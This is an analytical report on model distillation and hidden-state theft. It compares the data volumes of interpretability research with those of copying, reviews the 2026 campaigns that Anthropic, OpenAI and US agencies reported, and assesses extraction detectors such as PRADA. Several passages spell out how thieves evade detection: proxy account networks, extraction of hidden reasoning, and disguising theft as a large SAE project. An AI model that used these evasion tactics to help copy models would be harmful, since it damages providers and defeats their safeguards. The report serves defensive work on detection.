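Recent results suggest that researchers could often manage with less data. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, trained a new kind of SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one of their tests, of how well a single feature could identify a concept, the new SAE matched one from Gemma Scope after about 6 million tokens, whereas the Gemma Scope SAE had trained on 8 billion. After 50 million tokens, the new SAE scored 78.9 per cent against 77.4. Activations for 50 million tokens from one layer of Llama would take up 1.6 TB.

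The new method doesn't account for all of the saving. Vafaii and colleagues also trained existing kinds of SAE on 50 million tokens, and the best of them scored 77.4 per cent, level with Gemma Scope. On a second test, of how precisely researchers could change one fact without disturbing others, the best existing method scored 74.8 per cent and Gemma Scope 75.6. The comparison isn't exact, since the newer SAEs used differently prepared data. Neither test measures how many very rare features an SAE has missed. Still, an outside researcher who asks for 8 billion tokens may need far fewer.

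Researchers also have legitimate reasons to save the data. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing hidden states for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Saved data also let them retrain SAEs with different settings. To train a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B without stalling, they had to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk, so it helps to keep the data close to the processors that use it.

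If the SAE were trained on the provider's machines, the researcher would need to take away only the SAE. With 131,072 features, a common size in Gemma Scope, an SAE for one layer of Llama would have about 4.3 billion parameters and take up 8.6 GB. The hidden states from 8 billion tokens take up about 30,000 times as much space.

### Projects that cover many layers

In 2024, training SAEs on every layer was practical only for small models. Lieberum and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B and 9B but trained SAEs on only three of the 46 layers of the 27B model. They saved about 20 PiB of activations in total. Activations from three layers of Llama over 8 billion tokens would take up 786 TB.

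Later projects covered every layer of models of that size. *Qwen-Scope* includes SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen models, the largest of which have 27 to 35 billion parameters. The team published the layers and widths but no token count. At 16 bits, the hidden states of all seven models total 1.8 MB per token, less than half of Llama 3.1 405B's. Running each billion tokens through all seven would have produced 1.8 PB.

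The largest published total is about 110 petabytes of data, which Google DeepMind stored to produce *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). *Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Part of the reason is that Google recorded more than the hidden state at the end of each layer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five public collections of SAEs. *Qwen-Scope* uses only hidden states, while the other four also cover the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network. Recording all three in every layer of Llama would produce 99 PB from 8 billion tokens, close to Google's total for all its Gemma 3 models.

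McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for the same project, describe three further methods:

- A transcoder learns to imitate a layer's feed-forward network using a small number of active features. It needs that network's input and output, so it takes two sets of numbers per token.
- A crosscoder learns one set of features from several layers at once, because a single feature can be spread across layers. McDougall and colleagues trained theirs on four layers of each model.
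- A cross-layer transcoder does for all the feed-forward networks together what a transcoder does for one. It therefore needs the inputs and outputs from every layer.

Training on Llama's activations for 8 billion tokens would take 524 TB of data for one transcoder, 1.0 PB for a four-layer crosscoder and 66 PB for a cross-layer transcoder. The last figure is hypothetical, since McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. A cross-layer transcoder's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, so one for a 126-layer model would be very expensive regardless of what the data costs.

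McDougall and colleagues adapted their SAEs to the chat versions of Gemma 3 using prompts people had written for chatbots and the Gemma models' answers to them. A thief copying a chatbot would want much the same kind of text.

### How research compares with theft

The table puts these projects in order of size alongside the estimated thefts. All volumes are for Llama 3.1 405B, uncompressed.

| Project or theft | Tokens | Layers | Volume |
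|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, 32 sentences | 640 (assumed) | 126 | 2.6 GB |
| Linear probes, as in Engels and colleagues | 247,000 | 1 | 8.1 GB |
| SAE, as in Delisle and Tan | 5 million | 1 | 164 GB |
| SAE, as in Vafaii and colleagues | 50 million | 1 | 1.6 TB |
| Theft of one skill | 100 million | 4 | 13 TB |
| SAE, as in *Beyond Token Scale* | 1 billion | 1 | 33 TB |
| SAE, as in Lieberum and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 | 262 TB |
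| Crosscoder, as in McDougall and colleagues | 8 billion (assumed) | 4 | 1.0 PB |
| Theft for a general student, low estimate | 10 billion | 4 | 1.3 PB |
| Theft for a general student, high estimate | 140 billion | 4 | 18 PB |
| SAEs on every layer | 8 billion | 126 | 33 PB |
| Theft for a general student, low estimate, all layers | 10 billion | 126 | 41 PB |

Probing one layer takes about 1,600 times less data than copying one skill, and patching takes even less. The amounts of data used for research and copying begin to overlap with SAEs. Training one on 8 billion tokens from a single layer takes 20 times as much data as copying a skill from four layers. Training a crosscoder takes an amount of data within about 20 per cent of the low estimate for a general student, with the same number of layers and nearly the same number of tokens.

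Transfer times overlap in the same way. At 10 gigabits per second, moving the data for the single-layer SAE would take 58 hours, and moving the data for SAEs on every layer would take about ten months.

Smaller SAE projects are harder to compare with a theft. The 50 million tokens that Vafaii and colleagues used would produce an eighth of the data needed to steal one skill. But a thief who needed only as many tokens as the smallest collections of reasoning traces contain would take 660 GB, which is less than a modest SAE project uses.

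These comparisons show how much data a research method can require, not how much outside researchers download. Google and the Qwen team ran the largest projects on their own models, so they did not need to send the data to anyone else. Outside researchers have worked on a smaller scale. Engels and Tegmark at MIT, and Delisle and Tan at the University of Chicago, took between 250,000 and 5 million hidden states from each layer they studied. They did not need to ask a provider for anything either, because their models were open, and Delisle and Tan ran theirs on rented cloud machines.

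A provider that opened a closed model to outsiders would therefore have no existing traffic to compare with their requests. If it allowed only probing and patching, requests for terabytes of data would be unusual. If it invited outsiders to repeat Google's work on its model, it would have to expect requests for petabytes, unless the work ran on the provider's machines.

### Experiments on a hosted model

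The nearest existing service of this kind is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. It keeps large open models loaded on shared machines so researchers don't have to run their own copies. Its users have included testers in a pilot programme for Llama 3.1 405B. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator.

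Researchers use NDIF through a programming library called NNsight. They write an experiment as ordinary code, for example to record the hidden states after layer 16 or replace some of them. NNsight turns the code into operations and sends them to the server, which carries them out while the model runs. The server returns only the values the researcher has marked to be saved.

The amount of data that leaves the server therefore depends on what the researcher marks for saving. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues change three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B while it reads the prompt "The truth is the", so that the model answers "lie" instead of "truth". The code saves the model's full output and then picks the most likely next token on the researcher's own computer. On the 405B model, the logits alone would take 257 KB for each token of the prompt, although the researcher needs only one word.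 Moving the line of code that picks the token to the server would avoid sending the logits.

This design doesn't stop users from saving hidden states. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues did so when they compared NDIF with Petals, an older system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers and returns its final hidden states to the user. The two systems were about equally fast at running a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at patching. Petals had to send hidden states to the user's computer for editing and then back again, while NDIF edited them on the server and returned only the measured effect.

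NNsight can also run training loops on the server, so a researcher could fit a probe there and save only its weights. In principle, they could train an SAE the same way, but training on billions of tokens would occupy a shared service for a long time. NDIF describes its typical jobs as much smaller, with some lasting only a fraction of a second.

Developers' own staff may work in a similar way. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers inspect and modify large models running on a remote cluster. Researchers can run any code on Garçon, so it is unsafe for them to share a copy of a model, and each needs a separate one. NDIF accepts only NNsight's lists of operations, so many users can share one copy.

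NDIF does not appear to have published a limit on how many tokens or bytes a user may take, or figures on how much data its users save. Figures on saved data would be the best available evidence of how much outside researchers download when they can choose the amount. They could still understate demand for a closed model's hidden states, because an NDIF user who wants petabytes of hidden states can download the open model and record them elsewhere.

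## What providers have detected in text-based copying campaigns

No theft of hidden states has been documented, so the closest evidence on detection comes from 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models through ordinary text services. The alleged copying used the models' answers or their reasoning traces.

### Thousands of accounts with little traffic each

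The first detailed report was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large numbers of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, a number one busy programmer might well reach.

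Coordination between the accounts revealed the campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. The prompts were also repetitive. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst. Tens of thousands of variations of it from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest copying, although a single one looks harmless. Anthropic also built classifiers to detect attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning.

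Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details, and sometimes from confirmation by other firms that had seen the same actors. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap.

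Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes larger campaigns and accuses seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was the largest Anthropic had measured, at over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic in ten days, using 5,380 accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, and Moonshot saved at least some of Claude's answers for training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did much the same, with over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July.

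The table shows the average traffic per account for each case where the companies gave enough figures to calculate it. It includes an earlier count of Alibaba's traffic and a campaign against OpenAI.

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against OpenAI, July peak | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Moonshot, relayed customers | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
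| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

Real use was probably less even, but a daily limit of a few hundred requests per account would have missed most of these campaigns.

The companies count exchanges, not tokens. If an exchange yields 1,000 tokens of output, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February case come to 150 million tokens, close to the 200 million assumed earlier for copying one skill from text alone. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to 151 billion tokens, slightly more than the high estimate for a general student. That much text would take up only about 600 GB. These conversions are very rough because programming sessions can be much longer.

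### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. The activity began at low volume on 1 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI logged 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from over 4,000 users, and it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that further investigation found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users. The requests logged at the July peak may therefore have come from only about a quarter of the users involved.

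The operators tried to make the models repeat hidden reasoning in a readable form. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption, and OpenAI didn't claim that all 16,000 attempts succeeded. Independent researchers tested related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and reported them to the companies. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses in its own systems, so it had information about these methods from outside researchers as well as from its own monitoring.

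OKDiario reports that by November OpenAI was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI removes whole networks of accounts at once and that bans rose sharply over the summer. These figures can't show what share of the copying OpenAI catches, because nobody knows how many accounts it misses.

OpenAI has tested internally how well its models resist attempts to extract their hidden reasoning. Automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and its updated safeguards. For reasoning from the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to OKDiario. The test covers only hidden reasoning, so it doesn't show how well OpenAI would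 detect someone collecting ordinary answers.

### The US government's advisory

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also say the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.

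The agencies tell AI companies to watch for three usage patterns:

- accounts that use far more than their type of subscription would suggest
- new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed
- traffic on the scale of a large business

They also recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers compare their records, because the accused companies split their requests among several providers. A provider that suspects copying should subtly alter its answers to make them less useful for training.

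Some details in the advisory look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 didn't come out until that August. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that anyone can download and run. These may be mistakes in compiling the lists, but they make the advisory a weak source for the details of any one campaign.

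### How long the campaigns ran

OpenAI's July case is the only one with both a start date and an end date. The campaign ended 27 days after the first requests and four days after the peak began. The 27-day figure could be misleading, because OpenAI wasn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group.

The dates for Alibaba suggest a much slower response. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic said Alibaba had generated over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, a period of about six weeks (Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). But in September Anthropic reported 151 million exchanges between May and July, so the campaign lasted at least ten weeks and perhaps 14.

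If the June figure was complete, at least 122 million more exchanges took place between 6 June and the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with nearly 3 million on the busiest day. Either Alibaba continued near its peak rate after Anthropic had reported it to the Senate, or Anthropic had at first missed much of the traffic. Both are possible, since Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000.

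For the other companies, Anthropic gives only the periods in which it counted traffic: 14 days for DeepSeek, 17 for Zhipu, 20 for Xiaomi and up to three months for Moonshot. The campaigns may have started earlier. The February post gives no dates, but Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model being trained. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

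Banning accounts didn't end the copying campaigns. New accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, according to Just Security, and all three companies from the February case reappear in Anthropic's September report.

A response at OpenAI's speed would be too slow to stop someone from copying hidden states. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry about 430 TB in four days, and copying one skill would take only about 13 TB. That figure assumes that using hidden states halves the number of tokens needed, to 100 million, and that the thief takes four layers of Llama 3.1 405B. In 27 days, the same link can carry 2.9 PB, more than twice the low estimate for a general student.

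### How reliable the accusations are

Most of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in the outcome. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pressed the US government to act against distillation. Anthropic also used its February findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking its July case to people associated with Moonshot.

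Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter.

China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the American accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a common, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations groundless and an attempt to smear China, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

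Even if the accusations are accurate, they don't show how much the copied text improved the Chinese models. The US agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. But some of the traffic served other purposes. Moonshot used Claude to answer its customers, and Alibaba used it to help build training systems.

Anthropic says distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so the copied text could have meaningfully improved the models trained on it. OpenAI's study of reasoning traces gives some reason for doubt, since most of the extra benefit from exact reasoning disappeared after further training. Only the accused companies could test this directly, by training the same model with and without the copied text.

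The published cases also provide little information about the campaigns that providers miss. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes one of the smaller known campaigns, in which someone sent over 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. Some published collections of reasoning traces contain 1,000 solutions or fewer, and a campaign of that size could easily go unnoticed. A company can also avoid contact with the provider by buying transcripts of other people's exchanges with a model from data vendors, as Anthropic says SenseTime did with Claude.

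False alarms are as hard to assess as missed campaigns, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a rate. False alarms may be common, since the proxy services also have ordinary customers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists professors, students, developers and hobbyists among the people in China who pay for access this way. It argues that this demand sustains the market and that the logs sold for distillation are a by-product. A provider that bans a whole network may therefore cut off many people who broke its location rules but weren't copying the model.

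Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading companies' efforts against misuse in general have had "mixed success". She added that the companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

### What applies to a small research programme

The copiers spread their traffic over thousands of accounts, and providers caught them largely by finding links between those accounts. In a programme with 20 approved research teams, a thief would probably have one account, in their own name, so the provider would have no linked accounts to find. Heavy use from the first day might only mean that a researcher had an experiment ready to run.

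Enforcement should be easier with so few users, because the provider already knows who holds each account and a researcher who loses access can't get a replacement account within hours.

This advantage depends on the vetting. Anthropic said in February that the people behind fraudulent accounts most often exploited its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups. Thieves have also used stolen login details and API keys, so they could gain access through an honest researcher's account. Providers' existing checks on locations and request metadata would still help in that case.

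Monitoring prompts would be less useful. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to detect attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning, but someone who receives hidden states could send ordinary text and ask for nothing suspicious. Repetition is also a poor clue, because honest researchers studying steering vectors may send thousands of very similar prompts.

If a programme returned hidden states for a chain of thought that the provider hides from customers, a researcher could probably reconstruct much of that text, because each hidden state contains information about its token. To keep the reasoning from researchers, the provider would have to exclude the hidden states for those tokens.

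The amount of data transferred would, however, give the provider one signal that text campaigns don't produce. Assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange, as before, the text from Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would fit on a single hard drive. Hidden states from four layers of Llama for the same tokens would take up about 20 PB. The provider's network would record a transfer that large, but the provider would still have to decide whether it was for legitimate research.

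The provider cannot see who uses the data once it has left. SenseTime's suppliers had logged exchanges that ordinary users made for their own purposes. Similarly, a researcher could download hidden states for an honest study and later sell them or have them stolen, and the download would look like any other in the provider's records.

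## Whether theft would stand out from research traffic

Stealing a single skill would probably stand out in a programme that allows only probing and patching, because it takes far more hidden states than either method needs. It would be much harder to notice among projects that train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which also collect hidden states for millions of new tokens. The table compares the traffic each activity would produce on Llama 3.1 405B. The volumes come from published experiments and the earlier estimates of theft. The other entries are inferred from how each method works, not measured on a real service.

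| Signal | Theft of one skill | Probing and patching | Training SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 13 TB | A few GB, or about 1 TB for probes on every layer | 0.2 to 524 TB per layer |
| Layers | About four | One, or all of them | One, several or all |
| Prompts | New problems, mostly in one subject | A small labelled set, or pairs of similar sentences | Varied text, nearly all new |
| Repeated inputs | Very few | Very many in patching | Very few |
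| Interventions | None | Constant in patching, none in probing | Only to test a finished SAE |
| Data taken away | Hidden states and outputs | Scores or probe weights, if the analysis can run on the provider's machines | The SAE, if training can run there; otherwise hidden states |
| Approved plan | Fits only a plan that needs a lot of data | Small and easy to check | Allows for large volumes |

### Volume and layers

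Byte counts alone can mislead a provider even in a programme without SAEs. A probing study of every layer can produce 1.0 TB, more than the 660 GB estimated earlier for the smallest skill theft, although the theft covers 20 times as many tokens. A provider would see the difference if it recorded tokens and layers separately.

The number of layers requested is a poor sign of theft by itself. A thief who wants to limit the data might take four layers spread through the model, but a researcher training a crosscoder does the same. Requests for every layer are no more suspicious, because patching often needs them. Counting tokens as well doesn't help identify a thief training a general student, because an honest crosscoder project can need the same number of layers and nearly as many tokens.

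A better clue may be whether someone also requests the model's outputs. Distillation needs them, but training an SAE takes only hidden states, and testing it requires outputs for just a small set of passages. So anyone who requests log-probabilities along with 100 million tokens of hidden states should have to explain why. But a thief could train on the text the model writes instead of log-probabilities, and any researcher studying a chatbot's answers also receives that text.

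### Prompts and interventions

A thief copying a skill such as programming would have the model answer many different problems at length. The problems would rarely repeat, because the same text produces the same hidden states each time. A typical SAE project also avoids repeats, but it uses text on every subject and mostly has the model read existing text. A narrow range of subjects and a large share of model-written tokens would therefore distinguish the thief from most SAE projects, but not from a researcher studying how the model writes code. A thief training a general student model would want varied text and so would look like an ordinary SAE project.

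Patching is easier to recognise. If a researcher takes 32 sentences of 20 tokens and replaces one hidden state at a time, at every token in each of 126 layers, the model has to run 32 × 20 × 126 = 80,640 times on the same 32 sentences. A thief would learn almost nothing from such traffic, so heavy repetition is good evidence of patching. Traffic without repetition could come from either theft or SAE training.

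Editing hidden states is also evidence against distillation, since a student trained on edited states would learn the edited behaviour. But the edits could be part of an attempt to recover weights. The published attacks on feed-forward networks use thousands of artificial inputs, which neither patching nor steering needs. A provider should therefore ask about any project that feeds thousands of unrelated artificial vectors into one layer, although some legitimate robustness studies also add random noise.

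### Raw data and the approved plan

A request for raw hidden states helps the provider spot theft only if researchers have an alternative. If they can fit a probe on the provider's machines and take away only its weights, the provider has reason to question anyone who asks for terabytes of hidden states instead. If the programme doesn't offer that option, every researcher has to take raw hidden states.

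A provider also has to decide what counts as a computed result. It could use a simple rule and treat any result that grows with the number of tokens as activation data. A file of hidden states grows with every token, but a finished probe or SAE is the same size however many tokens it was trained on. The rule would also cover an SAE's feature values, which should be covered because the SAE can rebuild an approximate hidden state from them. Some harmless results would be covered too, such as one probe score per token, but a score takes 2 bytes and a hidden state takes 32.8 KB, so an exception for very small results would be safe enough.

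The approved research plan is probably the most useful signal, because ordinary text services have nothing like it. If a plan states the method, layers, type of text and number of tokens, the provider can calculate the expected traffic. A team that trains probes on 500,000 tokens from one layer should collect 500,000 hidden states. Copying one skill takes 400 million, or 800 times as many. Comparing traffic with the plan would also expose someone who stole a probing team's login details and started collecting data on that scale.

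A careful thief would apply for a project that needs a lot of data. Training an SAE on a billion tokens from one layer takes a billion hidden states, more than twice as many as the skill theft requires. If the agreement lets the researcher choose the layers and text, the thief's requests would comply with it. The thief could even train and publish the SAE, thereby completing the promised work. Departing from the plan wouldn't prove theft either, because honest researchers also change layers or repeat experiments when a result surprises them.

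### Detecting theft from the queries alone

Research on detecting model extraction began with image classifiers and has mostly examined the queries. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) covers thieves who have few real images and make artificial ones by changing earlier images in a controlled way. The paper's detection method, also called PRADA, stores some of each customer's images and measures the distance from every new image to the closest stored one that the model put in the same class.

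For honest customers, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution, while artificial images produce spikes at a few distances. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it runs a standard normality test on them and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two models. On the one that reads handwritten digits, it caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a third after 5,560. It raised no false alarms for simulated honest customers. The third attack began with thousands of random images, and the alarm came soon after the attack switched to more useful ones.

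With a model that recognises traffic signs, one of four attacks went undetected at the two lower thresholds. The highest threshold caught it after 440 queries, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. But this rate excludes honest queries from self-driving cars, which photograph the same sign repeatedly as they approach it. Such sequences caused many false alarms at the highest threshold.

Patching also produces long runs of nearly identical inputs, so a test like PRADA might flag the researcher and miss a thief who sends ordinary text. PRADA might be better suited to monitoring edits to hidden states, because the artificial vectors in a weight-recovery attack resemble the artificial images it was designed to detect. Both points are guesses based on how PRADA works.

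Many thieves don't need artificial images. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) studied a thief who sends ordinary photographs from a public collection to an image classifier and trains a copy on the answers. Copies of five classifiers reached 75 to 97 per cent of the originals' accuracy. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA unsuitable for detecting this kind of theft.

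Atli and colleagues trained a detector to separate the images a service is meant to classify from all others. For services that classify traffic signs or eye scans, it caught 99 per cent of the thief's photographs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest customers' images. For a service that recognises 256 categories, many of them everyday objects, it caught 63 per cent and wrongly flagged 44 per cent, because the thief's photographs showed similar objects. They conclude that a thief with enough images of the kind the service is meant to classify would look like an honest customer, and that every detector that relies on spotting out-of-place inputs has this weakness.

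A frontier language model accepts almost any text, so it is much more like the service for everyday objects than the one for traffic signs. The provider could still spot some unusual queries by comparing them with the team's research plan. For example, thousands of programming problems would be out of place in a study of medical answers. This comparison wouldn't help with an SAE project that needs text on every subject.

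Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) examines whether detectors of this type, which analyse the distribution of a customer's queries, can come with a guarantee. A defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches thieves and stops them from copying the model. Karchmer proves that an efficient defence with a basic form of completeness cannot also be sound if a decision tree of reasonable size can represent the model.

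The proof depends on an assumption from cryptography called Learning Parity with Noise. It concerns a secret set of positions in a string of 0s and 1s. A solver sees many strings and is told whether each has an odd or even number of 1s in those positions, but some of the answers are wrong. The assumption is that no efficient method can find the secret positions. If the assumption holds, a thief can learn the model using queries that no efficient test can distinguish from honest ones.

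The theorem covers decision trees, not language models, and a detector without a guarantee may still catch many real thieves. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on prompts alone, but it applies only to defences that look only at queries. It doesn't rule out detection by a provider that runs an access programme and knows who each researcher is, which layers they request, how much data they take and what they said they would do.

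### Error rates of detectors for language models

Recent detectors for text services have much better published results. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) test queries in batches of 1,500. They use a small language model to turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure how much the batch differs from past honest traffic, so the detector needs no examples of theft.

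In tests on 14 pairs of honest and extraction traffic, the detector wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of honest batches and caught every batch that came entirely from a thief. It caught 93.7 per cent of batches when a tenth of the queries came from a thief, and 59.0 per cent when a twentieth did. It also needed large batches. In a smaller comparison where a tenth of the queries came from a thief, it caught 93.6 per cent of batches of 1,500 queries but 4.8 per cent of batches of 100.

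PRADA did badly on the same kind of text. When Liu and colleagues kept its original scoring as far as possible, it flagged 51.6 per cent of honest users and 49.0 per cent of thieves, so its alarms would not help a provider tell the two apart.

The new detector would be hard to use in an interpretability programme. In the tests, the honest traffic included chatbot questions, film reviews and news, while some of the thieves sent text derived from Wikipedia. Interpretability researchers also use large collections of general text, so the detector might mistake them for thieves.

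A new programme also has no past traffic to compare against, and a thief among its first users would contaminate the traffic used for later comparisons. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such contamination by mixing extraction queries into the supposedly honest reference traffic. With 1 per cent contamination, the detector caught 31.0 per cent of the batches in which 5 per cent of queries came from a thief, down from 59.7 per cent. With 5 per cent contamination, it wrongly flagged 62.7 per cent of honest batches. In a programme of 20 equally active teams, one thief would supply 5 per cent of the traffic.

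However, a thief who makes queries look ordinary gets a less accurate copy. In one test, choosing queries closer to honest traffic reduced detection from 84 to 70 per cent when the thief's queries made up a twentieth of the traffic, but it also reduced the copied model's accuracy from 76 to 67 per cent.

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with a similar result. A small student model learned from 3,000 questions and answers. Questions from a public mathematics dataset raised its score in school mathematics by 10.4 points, while real users' prompts, weighted towards the useful topic, raised it by 2.2. Both experiments used text, but a thief with hidden states might learn more from ordinary prompts, because every token supplies training targets at several layers.

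Some low error rates were measured in conditions that don't match research use. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a defence that calculates a suspicion score from the length of a query, words such as "define" and "explain", and the number of queries so far. In 500 simulated honest sessions of 50 medical queries each, it triggered wrongly in 1.3 per cent with a threshold of 0.5 and in none with a threshold of 0.6. But the part of the score that depends on the number of queries reaches 0.07 after 50 queries. A researcher could easily send 500 in a day, and at the same rate that part alone would then reach 0.7, above both thresholds.

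The companies' own figures are hard to apply for a similar reason. Anthropic's figures describe safeguards that protect Claude's reasoning from customers of a text service. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic puts the false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to each request, a researcher who sends 10,000 requests could set off up to ten false alarms.

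Anthropic said the copiers' prompts also differed from normal usage in volume, structure and focus (quoted in The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries*, 2026). Interpretability research also differs in all three ways.

Timing can link accounts whose prompts look harmless. Khilar uses only the times when requests arrive and answers finish to find accounts that run on the same software. An earlier content-based test had identified 12 to 31 per cent of a campaign's accounts. In simulations of several kinds of group, the timing method started with a fifth of the accounts and found most of the rest within 20 minutes. It ranked a member of the group above an unrelated account in 92 to 100 per cent of comparisons.

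One of those groups represented a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts, and its traffic looked just like a copying campaign. According to Khilar, timing shows that accounts share machinery but not why they share it. A provider would have the same difficulty telling an automated research project from a copying campaign.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector with low error rates produces mostly false alarms if thieves are rare. Suppose a provider runs 500 projects, one of which is a theft. Its detector catches 95 per cent of thefts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest projects:

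false alarms = 499 × 0.02 ≈ 10

chance that a flagged project is the theft = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 10) ≈ 9 per cent

A flagged project is more than 40 times as likely to be the theft as one picked at random, but it is still probably legitimate research. A flag would be reason enough to ask the research team questions, but not to accuse them of theft.

The table repeats the calculation with other error rates. The published rates are for text traffic, and some are per batch or per request, so applying them per project is only illustrative.

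| Check | Thefts caught | Honest projects flagged, out of 499 | Chance that a flagged project is the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 10 | 9% |
| PRADA on text, as tested by Liu and colleagues | 49.0% | 257 | 0.2% |
| The batch detector of Liu and colleagues | 100% | 1.5 | 40% |
| Anthropic's upper limit, from The Straits Times | 95% (assumed) | 0.5 | 66% |
| A volume alarm, if one honest project in ten trains a large SAE | 95% (assumed) | 50 | 2% |
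| Two independent checks, each as in the example | 90% | 0.2 | 82% |

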